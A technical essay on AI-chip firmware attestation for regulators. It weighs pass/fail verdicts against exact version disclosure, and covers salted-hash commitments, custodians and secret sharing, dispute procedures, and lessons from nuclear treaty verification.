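A verdict leaves out the chip's exact measurement, which the regulator may need months later if someone finds a flaw in a build that used to pass. The chip could attach a sealed copy of its measurement to each report, for somebody to open only in a dispute. Sealing here means fixing and hiding a value, not the TPM function that ties data to one configuration.

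### The proposal of 2003

The idea is slightly older than property-based attestation. *Improving End-user Security and Trustworthiness of TCG-Platforms* (Kursawe and Stüble, 2003) proposed letting computer owners replace the measurements in their reports with values they chose, so that a content provider couldn't insist on one operating system. But the true values would still matter in some cases, such as when a bank is liable for the software it gives its customers. The TPM would therefore add the true values to the report, encrypted with the TPM vendor's key. If a customer took the bank to court, the vendor or the court could decrypt them to check whether the customer had used the right software.

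In the version that Sadeghi and Stüble described in 2004, the provider and the customer also sign a contract that defines the required property. Sadeghi and Stüble objected that the provider cannot check the property online, so a customer with the wrong software would get the service anyway, and the provider would find out only if the case went to court. They preferred a proof that the hidden configuration is on a certified list.

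An AI chip could combine the two approaches. The regulator would get a verdict or proof immediately, and could use the sealed measurement to reassess that result if the certifier later changed its mind about a build.

### The procedure

The chip could seal its measurement with a commitment instead of encryption, as in the 2006 and 2008 protocols. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that commits to its AI model during an audit and so can't switch models afterwards.

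*IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing language-model services, gives a simple construction:

c = Hash(m | r)

Here m is the chip's measurement, r is a random number, and the bar joins them. With a translator outside the chip, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The regulator sends a nonce.
2. The chip's security module, not the host computer, picks a new r and computes c.
3. The module signs c together with the nonce and the chip's identifier.
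4. The translator receives m and r, checks that they produce c, and looks for a certificate that covers m. It signs a verdict that includes c.
5. The regulator timestamps the verdict and the chip's signed commitment, and stores both.
6. A custodian keeps m and r.
7. If there is a dispute, the custodian hands over m and r. The regulator recomputes the hash, compares it with the stored c, checks the old signature, and looks up m in the certifier's list.

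The check in step 4 ensures that the verdict and the commitment refer to the same measurement. The translator should then delete its copies so that it does not become a second custodian.

The sealed measurements take little storage. If 1,000 chips reported every hour, they would produce about 8.8 million reports a year. With 48 bytes for each measurement and 16 for each random number, the custodian would need about 560 megabytes to store them.

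### Why a plain hash fails

A plain hash would fail here, as in the 2006 and 2008 protocols, because the regulator could hash every known measurement and look for a match. Checking tens of builds would take little time.

The remedy is a random number like r, usually called a salt, and it has to be long. A 32-bit salt and six builds give about 26 billion combinations, which a single modern GPU can hash in seconds. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* gives 128 bits as the minimum salt length for signed tokens. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try.

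The salt also has to be new for every report. If a chip reused its salt, its commitments would stay the same until its firmware changed, so the regulator could see when the operator had patched the chip. If the whole fleet shared one salt, the regulator could group the chips by firmware build.

Encryption has the same weakness if it always turns the same measurement into the same ciphertext. Anyone with the vendor's public key could encrypt the six known measurements and compare the results with the sealed one. Kursawe and Stüble's design therefore needs an encryption scheme that adds fresh randomness each time.

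### Token formats with hidden details

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines a signed token in which salted hashes replace some details. The holder can later reveal a detail by supplying its value and salt, without breaking the signature or exposing the other hidden details. The IETF published this as a proposed standard in November 2025.

*Selective Disclosure CBOR Web Tokens (SD-CWT)* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2026) describes a more compact version that comes close to what a chip would need. Its example is an inspection certificate that shows the pass or fail result, the latest inspection date and the country, but includes the inspector's license number, the earlier dates and the postal code only as salted hashes. A chip's token could show the property and hide the measurement in the same way. The draft dates from June 2026 and was set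 to expire on December 3.

In both formats, the holder decides what to reveal and may reveal nothing. A regulator would need a separate rule obliging the holder to open a measurement in a dispute. The rule should also limit when the regulator may ask, because coerced disclosure is among the security concerns Prorock and colleagues list.

### Lessons from nuclear declarations

Arms-control researchers have designed similar procedures for more sensitive secrets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) considers how North Korea could declare its nuclear sites without handing the United States a list of targets. North Korea would commit to the complete list at the start of negotiations, then open it one site at a time as the talks progressed.

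One proposal for verifying North Korea's declared sites divides the country into a grid of 151,200 points, with a commitment for each point, although only 100 to 200 sites are expected. A Merkle tree combines the commitments into a single hash. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the location, and North Korea could prove whether the original declaration included it. A chip operator could similarly publish one hash a week that combines entries for every chip it owns, including idle ones.

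Each site's entry also has layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility and its status, and contains a hash of an inner layer with details such as the number of warheads. A chip could put its SVN in an outer layer and its exact measurement in an inner one. Each layer would need its own salt.

Philippe and colleagues also include a random number from the inspectors in the commitment, which shows that the state made it after receiving that number. In the chip procedure, the nonce does this, and the timestamp shows that the commitment existed by a certain date. For repeated declarations, each signed commitment would include a hash of the previous one, so the state couldn't replace part of its history unnoticed.

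A hash function may weaken over the years. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that the commitment stays secure if at least one of them does. Rival states could each choose one that they trust. If doubts arose later, the parties could renew old commitments with newer functions, but they would need the original salts and would have to act before anyone could forge an opening.

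No state is known to have made a declaration in this form. In a related proposal, the *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) suggests that a state could voluntarily limit its deployed missiles and periodically show that some silos are empty, using a cryptographically protected declaration and satellite images. Public random number generators would help choose the silos.

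### Who keeps the opening value

Whoever holds a report's salt can open its commitment, so the choice of custodian affects both secrecy and the chance of settling a dispute:

| Custodian | What it could leak | How it could lose the value | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | its own patch records, which it already knows | carelessness, or deliberate deletion | its chips ran the flawed build |
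| Chip vendor | the patch records of all its customers | bankruptcy, or a failed storage system | to protect its reputation, or on its government's orders |
| Escrow agent | the records of every operator it serves | one failure could affect all of them | pressure from its host state |
| Several parties jointly | the records, if enough parties collude or suffer a break-in | too many parties lose their shares | too many parties object |

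In the joint arrangement, each party holds a share of the salt. A chosen number of shares is enough to rebuild the salt, and fewer reveal nothing about it.

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to void its online election because one of three trustees lost his part of the decryption key and the system needed all three parts to decrypt the result, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. For the new election, any two of the three parts were enough. The IACR could hold its vote again, but if the key to sealed measurements is lost, a regulator can't repeat the original attestation to replace them.

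Suppose each of three custodians has a 5% chance of losing its share of the salt and a 5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If opening requires all three shares, the chance of loss is 14.3% and the chance of a leak is about 0.01%. If any two shares are enough, both chances are about 0.7%. A single custodian with the whole salt would have a 5% chance of losing it and a 5% chance of leaking it.

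The chip could also encrypt m and r to an escrow agent's public key, as in Kursawe and Stüble's design, and include the result in its signed report. The regulator would store the encrypted package, so the operator couldn't lose or delete it. But anyone who stole the agent's private key could read every package the regulator had stored. The parties could reduce this risk by splitting that key among the operator's state, the regulator's state and a neutral party, with any two able to decrypt. Neither state could then decrypt a package alone or stop the other state and the neutral party from decrypting it.

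### Refusal and loss

An operator that is likely to lose a dispute has a reason to delete its salts. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying compliance with rules on AI training, treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

A regulator would need a more exact rule. It has to presume the worst possibility, that any chip with an unopened report ran uncertified firmware. If it presumed instead that the chip ran the build in dispute, build 1, an operator that had run build 5, which has no cap, would prefer to claim it had lost the salt, because build 1 at least had a valid certificate in March.

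This would be harsh on an operator that lost a few salts by accident. Before any dispute begins, the rule could let an operator report lost salts without penalty for up to perhaps five chips in the fleet of 1,000, and have those chips inspected instead. The limit would be too low for an operator to hide a large group of uncapped chips.

The presumption should apply only if the operator was the custodian. Otherwise, a vendor or rival state that held the operator's salts could incriminate the operator by losing them. An operator that uses an outside custodian should also be allowed to keep its own copy and open its reports voluntarily.

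The regulator could test the custodian each year by asking it to open 20 randomly chosen old reports. If the custodian had lost 10% of the salts, the test would detect the loss about 88% of the time. The operator would give up some secrecy about only a few old reports.

The rule also has to set a storage period. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, assumes that the provider keeps its evidence available. For firmware, the period should last at least as long as the regulator can act on a violation, perhaps five years.

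### A dispute over build 1

Suppose that on March 15, before the vendor released build 4, the fleet in the running example had 250 chips on build 1, 450 on build 2 and 300 on build 3. All 1,000 passed attestation. In June, a researcher discovers that users can lift the cap on build 1. By then, only 100 chips still run it, and they fail as soon as the certifier withdraws that build's certificate. The regulator also wants to find the 150 chips that ran build 1 in March but have since moved to another build.

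In a full opening, the operator gives the regulator all 1,000 measurements and salts for March 15. The regulator can then identify the 250 chips and verify the answer itself. But it also learns whether each of the other 750 chips ran build 2 or build 3, which is irrelevant to the dispute.

The operator could instead prove that a chip's March commitment does not contain build 1, using the salt from March and the 2006 exclusion proof by Chen and colleagues. It could do this for 750 chips but not for the other 250. The proofs would reveal nothing else about the 750 chips.

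The vendor would have to prepare for this before March, because the 2006 proof works with Pedersen commitments, not salted hashes. A salted hash would need a more general method called a commit-and-prove argument. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), which combines this method with attestation to check bills for AI services, describes it as proving that the prover knows the value inside the commitment and that a certain statement about that value is true.

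A chip that ran the uncertified build 5 in March could still prove that it hadn't run build 1, if the translator had wrongly passed it. The regulator should therefore ask for a proof that the chip ran either build 2 or build 3, the only other certified builds at the time. An honest operator would reveal nothing extra, because the regulator already knows which builds had certificates. But if a flaw in build 2 led to another dispute in September, the two answers together would show which 300 chips had run build 3.

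A neutral examiner would be simpler than a proof. The operator would open all 1,000 commitments for the examiner, who would give the regulator only the list of 250 chips. Both sides would have to trust the examiner, who would see the whole fleet's builds for that day.

An opened measurement can also help to show who made a mistake:

| Opened measurement | Verdict in March | Probable source of the error |
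|---|---|---|
| build 3 | fail | the translator |
| build 5 | pass | the translator, unless a secret certificate covered build 5 |
| build 1 | pass | the certifier, if its review should have found the flaw |
| does not match the commitment | either | the custodian, who supplied the wrong values |

Running build 1 in March did not by itself break the rule, because the build had a valid certificate. The regulator should mark those 250 verdicts as unreliable and look for other evidence, such as network logs and job records. The regulator would have more reason for concern if the 250 chips had formed a single cluster than if they had been scattered among unrelated jobs.

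### What an opening leaves open

The opened measurement shows which firmware the chip measured, but it doesn't show whether the cap held while the chip was running. Build 1 has the same measurement whether or not anyone exploited the flaw.

An opening is also worthless if the operator had extracted the chip's signing key, and it provides no information about chips that never reported.

To find out what the 250 chips did in March, the regulator would need records from that time. Several proposals for AI verification would use stored commitments to preserve such records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes firmware that interrupts the chip at random moments and hashes the part of the AI model in its memory. The chip can sign the hash and send it to a central server, and must wait for an acknowledgment before it continues. The owner keeps the original data, and an inspector can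 later demand the data behind any hash. These hashes have no salt, but the data behind them is much harder to guess than the firmware behind a firmware hash, because even a rough version of the data has more than 2^1,000,000 possible values. The exception would be a publicly available model, whose data a regulator could hash for comparison.

*OVIG* has the provider record its commitments on a blockchain and then checks randomly chosen parts of the training run. It does not keep data private during disputes, which would defeat much of the purpose of a property-based scheme.

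*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that hashes all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The regulator receives only the hashes, and a passive optical splitter lets the operator confirm this. The operator stores the original traffic for as long as the agreement requires. If the regulator challenges a hash, the corresponding traffic goes to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the regulator. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

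Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team, but nobody has built one yet. The device wouldn't reveal whether anyone had lifted the cap on build 1 to speed up traffic between chips inside the data center. Detecting that would require taps on the internal network, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to a later paper.

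## Deciding how much of the exact version a regulator should see

A regulator that received each chip's exact firmware version would still need a certifier to say which builds enforce the cap. But it wouldn't need the translator or the sealed records, so hiding versions has to bring enough benefit to justify adding them.

Operators of NVIDIA chips already have version records they could hand over. The release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* show that the tool lists each machine's firmware and driver versions, checks machines against NVIDIA's database of known vulnerabilities, and can produce a signed PDF of the inventory. But for attestation, NVIDIA explained in May 2026, the tool receives only a pass or a fail from the company's attestation service. The inventory data come from a program on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could probably alter the versions, and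 NVIDIA's signature on the PDF would show only that NVIDIA issued it.

*Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions only chips' identity and location, not their firmware versions, among the records the tool supplies for export-control audits.

### The case for hiding versions

A stolen inventory would show attackers which sites to target. In the running example, it would identify the 100 chips on build 1 and the data centers that house them. If build 1 also had a flaw that let outsiders copy AI models, attackers would know where to exploit it. A national regulator might hold inventories for dozens of operators, so one break-in could expose every operator's inventory.

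Attackers can often find out versions without stealing a regulator's list. Anyone who rents a GPU from a cloud provider can usually read its driver and vBIOS versions with NVIDIA's standard command-line tool. Secrecy therefore mainly protects clusters that aren't rented out, such as an AI company's training cluster or a military one. Faster patching would make a stolen list outdated sooner, but operators can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet, and computer makers have taken weeks or months to deliver patches for Intel flaws. A leak is therefore a real danger for private clusters, especially in the weeks around the disclosure of a flaw.

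Hiding versions also makes it harder for a regulator to favor one vendor's build, which was one of Sadeghi and Stüble's original aims. But chip identifiers and import records usually reveal the maker, and a biased regulator could pressure the certifier instead. A law requiring the regulator to accept every certified build, with a right of appeal, would protect vendors more directly.

Exact versions can also expose trade secrets. A version string can reveal a build that the vendor made for one large customer, and update dates can show when an AI company interrupted its training runs. However, verdicts reveal some of this too. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that even a series of aggregate attestations may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. A regulator that received hourly verdicts would notice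 300 chips going silent together on a Sunday night, even if it didn't know that they were moving from build 2 to build 3. Less frequent reports would hide more of this but delay the discovery of violations.

Critics of monitoring also fear that governments will find new uses for the data. O'Gara and colleagues warn that hardware mechanisms could help governments suppress legitimate activities, and want limits on who may see and act on the information. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) counts the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst possible failures.

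The terms of monitoring can change quickly. In December 2025, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence as opt-in software for a customer's own use. Less than a year later, the company said it would make the tool compulsory for AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States. Similarly, a regulator that collected versions to find security flaws might later use them to penalize slow patching or delay an operator's license. But versions contain no information about what people type into an AI system, so privacy concerns apply much more to workload records.

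### What a host state might accept

Hiding versions matters most when a state would otherwise refuse any checks. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that inspections gave each side reassurance and a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspections.

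Arms-control experts have since built instruments that limit what inspectors learn. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they developed a detector that distinguished missile types by their neutron signatures with little disruption, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes information barriers, which let an instrument take sensitive measurements of a warhead but keep the data inside a protected system. Radiation spectra contain so much information that it is hard to prove they reveal no secrets. A single firmware version contains far less, but years of dated version records from a whole fleet could reveal a lot.

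Researchers have proposed similar limits for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its framework on accounting for computation, partly because this is less intrusive than tracking other resources. An article in *Lawfare* argues that the United States and China could verify an AI treaty by running agreed code on private data and sharing only the results.

It is less clear that firmware versions would be a sticking point. A government would probably worry more about revealing what its chips are working on. There is also little Chinese research to consult. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the treaty-oriented AI verification community in mainland China as "essentially nonexistent".

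Verdicts that satisfy the host state may also fail to convince its rival. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state restricts its data because it fears spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks. Those demands renew the fear of spying.

### The checks a regulator loses

| Check | With exact versions | With verdicts only |
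|---|---|---|
| Match chips to a new security advisory | sort the inventory by build | wait for the certifier to act, then ask every chip again |
| Test the exact build in use | load it onto a test chip and try to lift the cap | test every certified build, if the certifier names them |
| Notice a build that only one customer has | look for a version that no other operator reports | rely on a public log of certificates |
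| Catch a certifier's mistake by comparison | compare violations across builds | see violations with no apparent connection |
| Study how a fleet changes | see slow updates and returns to older builds | see the same verdict throughout |

Suppose inspectors find from network logs that three chips have exceeded the bandwidth cap, and all three run build 1. Only 100 of the 1,000 chips run that build, so if the violations had nothing to do with the firmware, the chance that all three chips would run it is about 1 in 1,000. A regulator with exact versions would suspect build 1 immediately and ask the certifier to examine it again. A regulator with only verdicts would see three certified chips that broke the rule for no obvious reason. It could ask the operator to open the sealed measurements of those three chips, but only if the scheme had included sealing from the start.

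Changes over time can also be suspicious. Suppose an operator moves 50 chips from build 3 back to build 1 a week before a large training run, when no one has yet reported the flaw. If the chips' stored minimum SVN allows the change, they keep passing, because both builds still have certificates. A regulator who saw exact versions could ask why the operator had reinstalled older firmware.

Some researchers want the verifier to see versions. Gloria Z writes that attestation reports need to include the versions of the trusted computing base, and that an auditor should treat older versions as insecure as soon as a patch for a vulnerability appears. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes confidential audits of AI models in which every participant checks the measurements for itself. This works because the participants use software that is open source or that they otherwise trust. The measurements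 therefore reveal little that is secret, unlike a list showing where a fleet runs old firmware.

In other designs, such as the one in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a service verifies its GPUs before it starts the AI model, and users rely on that check instead of examining the GPU evidence themselves. The GPU verifier is part of the software that the service attests, so it resembles a translator that attests itself. These users have much less need than a regulator to compare builds or study a fleet's history.

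### The day the flaw becomes public

When a researcher reveals the flaw in build 1, a regulator that sees exact versions can identify the 100 affected chips from its latest records. If the chips report daily, those records are at most a day old.

A regulator with only verdicts has to wait until the certifier withdraws the certificate, then request new proofs from all 1,000 chips. Suppose some chips are offline for repairs and the operator withholds reports from others:

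| Chips | Actual state | New verdict | Last version on record, if disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | sound build, responding | pass | builds 2 to 4 |
| 60 | build 1, responding | fail | build 1 |
| 30 | sound build, offline for repairs | none | builds 2 to 4 |
| 40 | build 1, reports withheld | none | build 1 |

If the regulator sees only verdicts, it can't tell which of the 70 silent chips last reported build 1, whereas seeing versions would let it send inspectors to those 40. Even without versions, the regulator can infer the build of the 60 chips that fail, so hiding versions protects an operator's patch record only until someone finds a flaw.

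A machine can fail to report for innocent reasons. NVIDIA fixed a bug in Fleet Intelligence that stopped a machine from sending its initial inventory when a single GPU was not visible to the monitoring software. The tool now sends a separate signal to show that its monitoring program is running. A regulator could require a similar one, but an operator could block both the signal and the verdicts.

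A deadline would be more reliable. If a chip sent no reports for more than three days, the regulator could treat it as noncompliant until an inspector had seen it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a stricter rule for hardware that existing methods cannot adequately verify. The operator would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors or other approved methods would continually confirm that it stayed off.

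How much a delay matters depends on the rule. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of a data center with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days, which would reach a threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Those 100 chips would each perform 10^15 operations per second. At the same speed, the 40 withheld chips would need about 290 days, so taking three days to find them would make little difference to a limit on training. The delay could matter much more if the flaw let someone steal a finished model, because the theft might take only hours.

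### Showing part of the version

A regulator can also see more than a verdict without receiving every chip's exact version. The table returns to the dispute in which 250 chips ran build 1 in March and 100 still ran it when a researcher found the flaw in June:

| Arrangement | What the regulator learns in June | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum SVN only | which 100 chips have an SVN below 2 | the same 100 chips |
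| Totals by version | that 100 chips run build 1, but not which ones | the size of the problem, but not its location |
| Disclosure after three months | which 250 chips ran build 1 in March | the same 250 chips, including 100 still on build 1 |
| Disclosure to a technical body | whatever the body may pass on | every version, if someone breaks into the body's records |
| Random inspection of 50 chips | that roughly a tenth of the fleet runs build 1 | the versions of the 50 sampled chips |

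A minimum SVN would be the easiest to add to a verdict, but several builds can share an SVN, so it would have to supplement the property certificate.

The regulator can use totals by version to see how large a problem is and whether it is shrinking. The translator would have to compile them, because the regulator could identify the chips from individual reports. Outsiders might still work out from the totals where a build runs. Suppose a data center with 50 chips loses power, and the total for build 1 drops from 100 to 50 that day. Anyone who knew about the power cut could infer that the site ran build 1. Daley recommends testing how much a monitoring system leaks when a rival repeats its queries or combines the results with other data. Monthly totals rounded to the nearest hundred would leak less, but could hide a group of 40 chips.

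Delayed disclosure lets the regulator study a fleet's history and look for mistakes by the certifier. It protects operators that update quickly but exposes slower ones, because 40% of the chips on the March list would still be vulnerable in June. The operator could instead disclose a version only after the chip had moved to another build. Even then, the regulator could tell that a chip with no disclosures had never updated.

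A technical body could carry out all five lost checks and give the regulator only its conclusions. It would keep records and look for patterns, whereas a translator can delete each measurement after issuing a verdict. Daley suggests a jointly governed secretariat that would compare narrowly defined records with chip inventories and request access to a site when the evidence pointed to a violation.

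A consultant already plays a related role at KAUST, a Saudi university whose supercomputer operates under US export-license conditions. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) discloses that the firm is a security consultant there, approved by the US Commerce Department. The paper recommends inventories that list individual serial numbers and continuous monitoring by an independent party. The firm sells this kind of work, and acknowledges that KAUST had unusually favorable conditions, including individually negotiated license terms and support from the head of state. KAUST also wanted the chips, whereas a rival state would be letting an outside body into data centers it already runs.

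Staffing a technical body could also be difficult, because it would need people who understand chip firmware, and the companies under inspection might want to hire them. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

With random inspection, the regulator receives verdicts for all the chips and exact versions for a sample. In June, a sample of 50 would usually include between two and nine chips on build 1, enough to show that the problem was widespread. But if the operator had a special build on only five chips, the sample would have about a 23% chance of including at least one of them. The regulator should choose the sample after the chips have sent their reports, so that the operator cannot update the chosen chips first.

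The regulator could check the sample remotely or send inspectors, who could also confirm that the chips were where the operator said they were. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to deploy, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously.

### Which arrangement suits which regulator

| Regulator | What it should normally see | Who should hold the exact versions | What should happen after a flaw |
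|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic agency | the exact version on each chip | the agency, with restricted access and a limit on storage time | the agency identifies the chips and sets a deadline for updates |
| Export-control authority | each chip's identity and location, a verdict on any location check in firmware, and a minimum SVN | an approved consultant or the vendor | the holder names the chips whose location check may not work |
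| Rival states under a treaty | verdicts and a list of silent chips | a joint technical body, or the operator in sealed form | the body names the chips, or the operator opens a random sample |

A domestic agency has the least reason to accept verdicts alone, because it can require disclosure by law, punish officials who leak, and send inspectors without crossing a border. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend starting with government oversight of AI laboratories while countries build the institutions for wider agreements. Military clusters may need an exception, since a leak there would do more harm. If the agency does not need continuous access to the records, it could leave them with the operator and demand them when a flaw appears, although a dishonest operator might alter them first.

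An export-control authority mainly wants to know where chips are. Alvarez & Marsal cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into mainland China by the end of 2025. Knowing firmware versions would do little to help the authority find those chips, unless it relied on a location check that ran in firmware.

The authority can offer licenses in return for information. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a sales executive at a US server company with an Asian hub in Malaysia said the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval. The executive also worried that new US rules would slow honest customers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that trustworthy monitoring could reduce the need to extend export controls to more countries, which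 would give operators another reason to cooperate. But a foreign host state may object to sending patch records to Washington, so an approved consultant should hold them where possible.

Rival states have the most reason to hide versions and to doubt each other's verdicts. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional inspection bodies play an especially large part in agreements between adversaries. The draft *International Agreement* would allow more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites. A joint technical body is therefore the best option if both sides will accept one. If they won't, sealing the measurements and opening some at random would preserve some of the checks that would otherwise be lost.

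The states would have to settle these terms before the first report. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* similarly says that the first step for military AI would be to agree on what each side shares for inspection. A treaty could start with verdicts and add exact versions later, but a state could not take back versions that its rival had already recorded. Even a treaty that started with verdicts should have chips seal their measurements from the first day, because nobody could reliably reconstruct them later.
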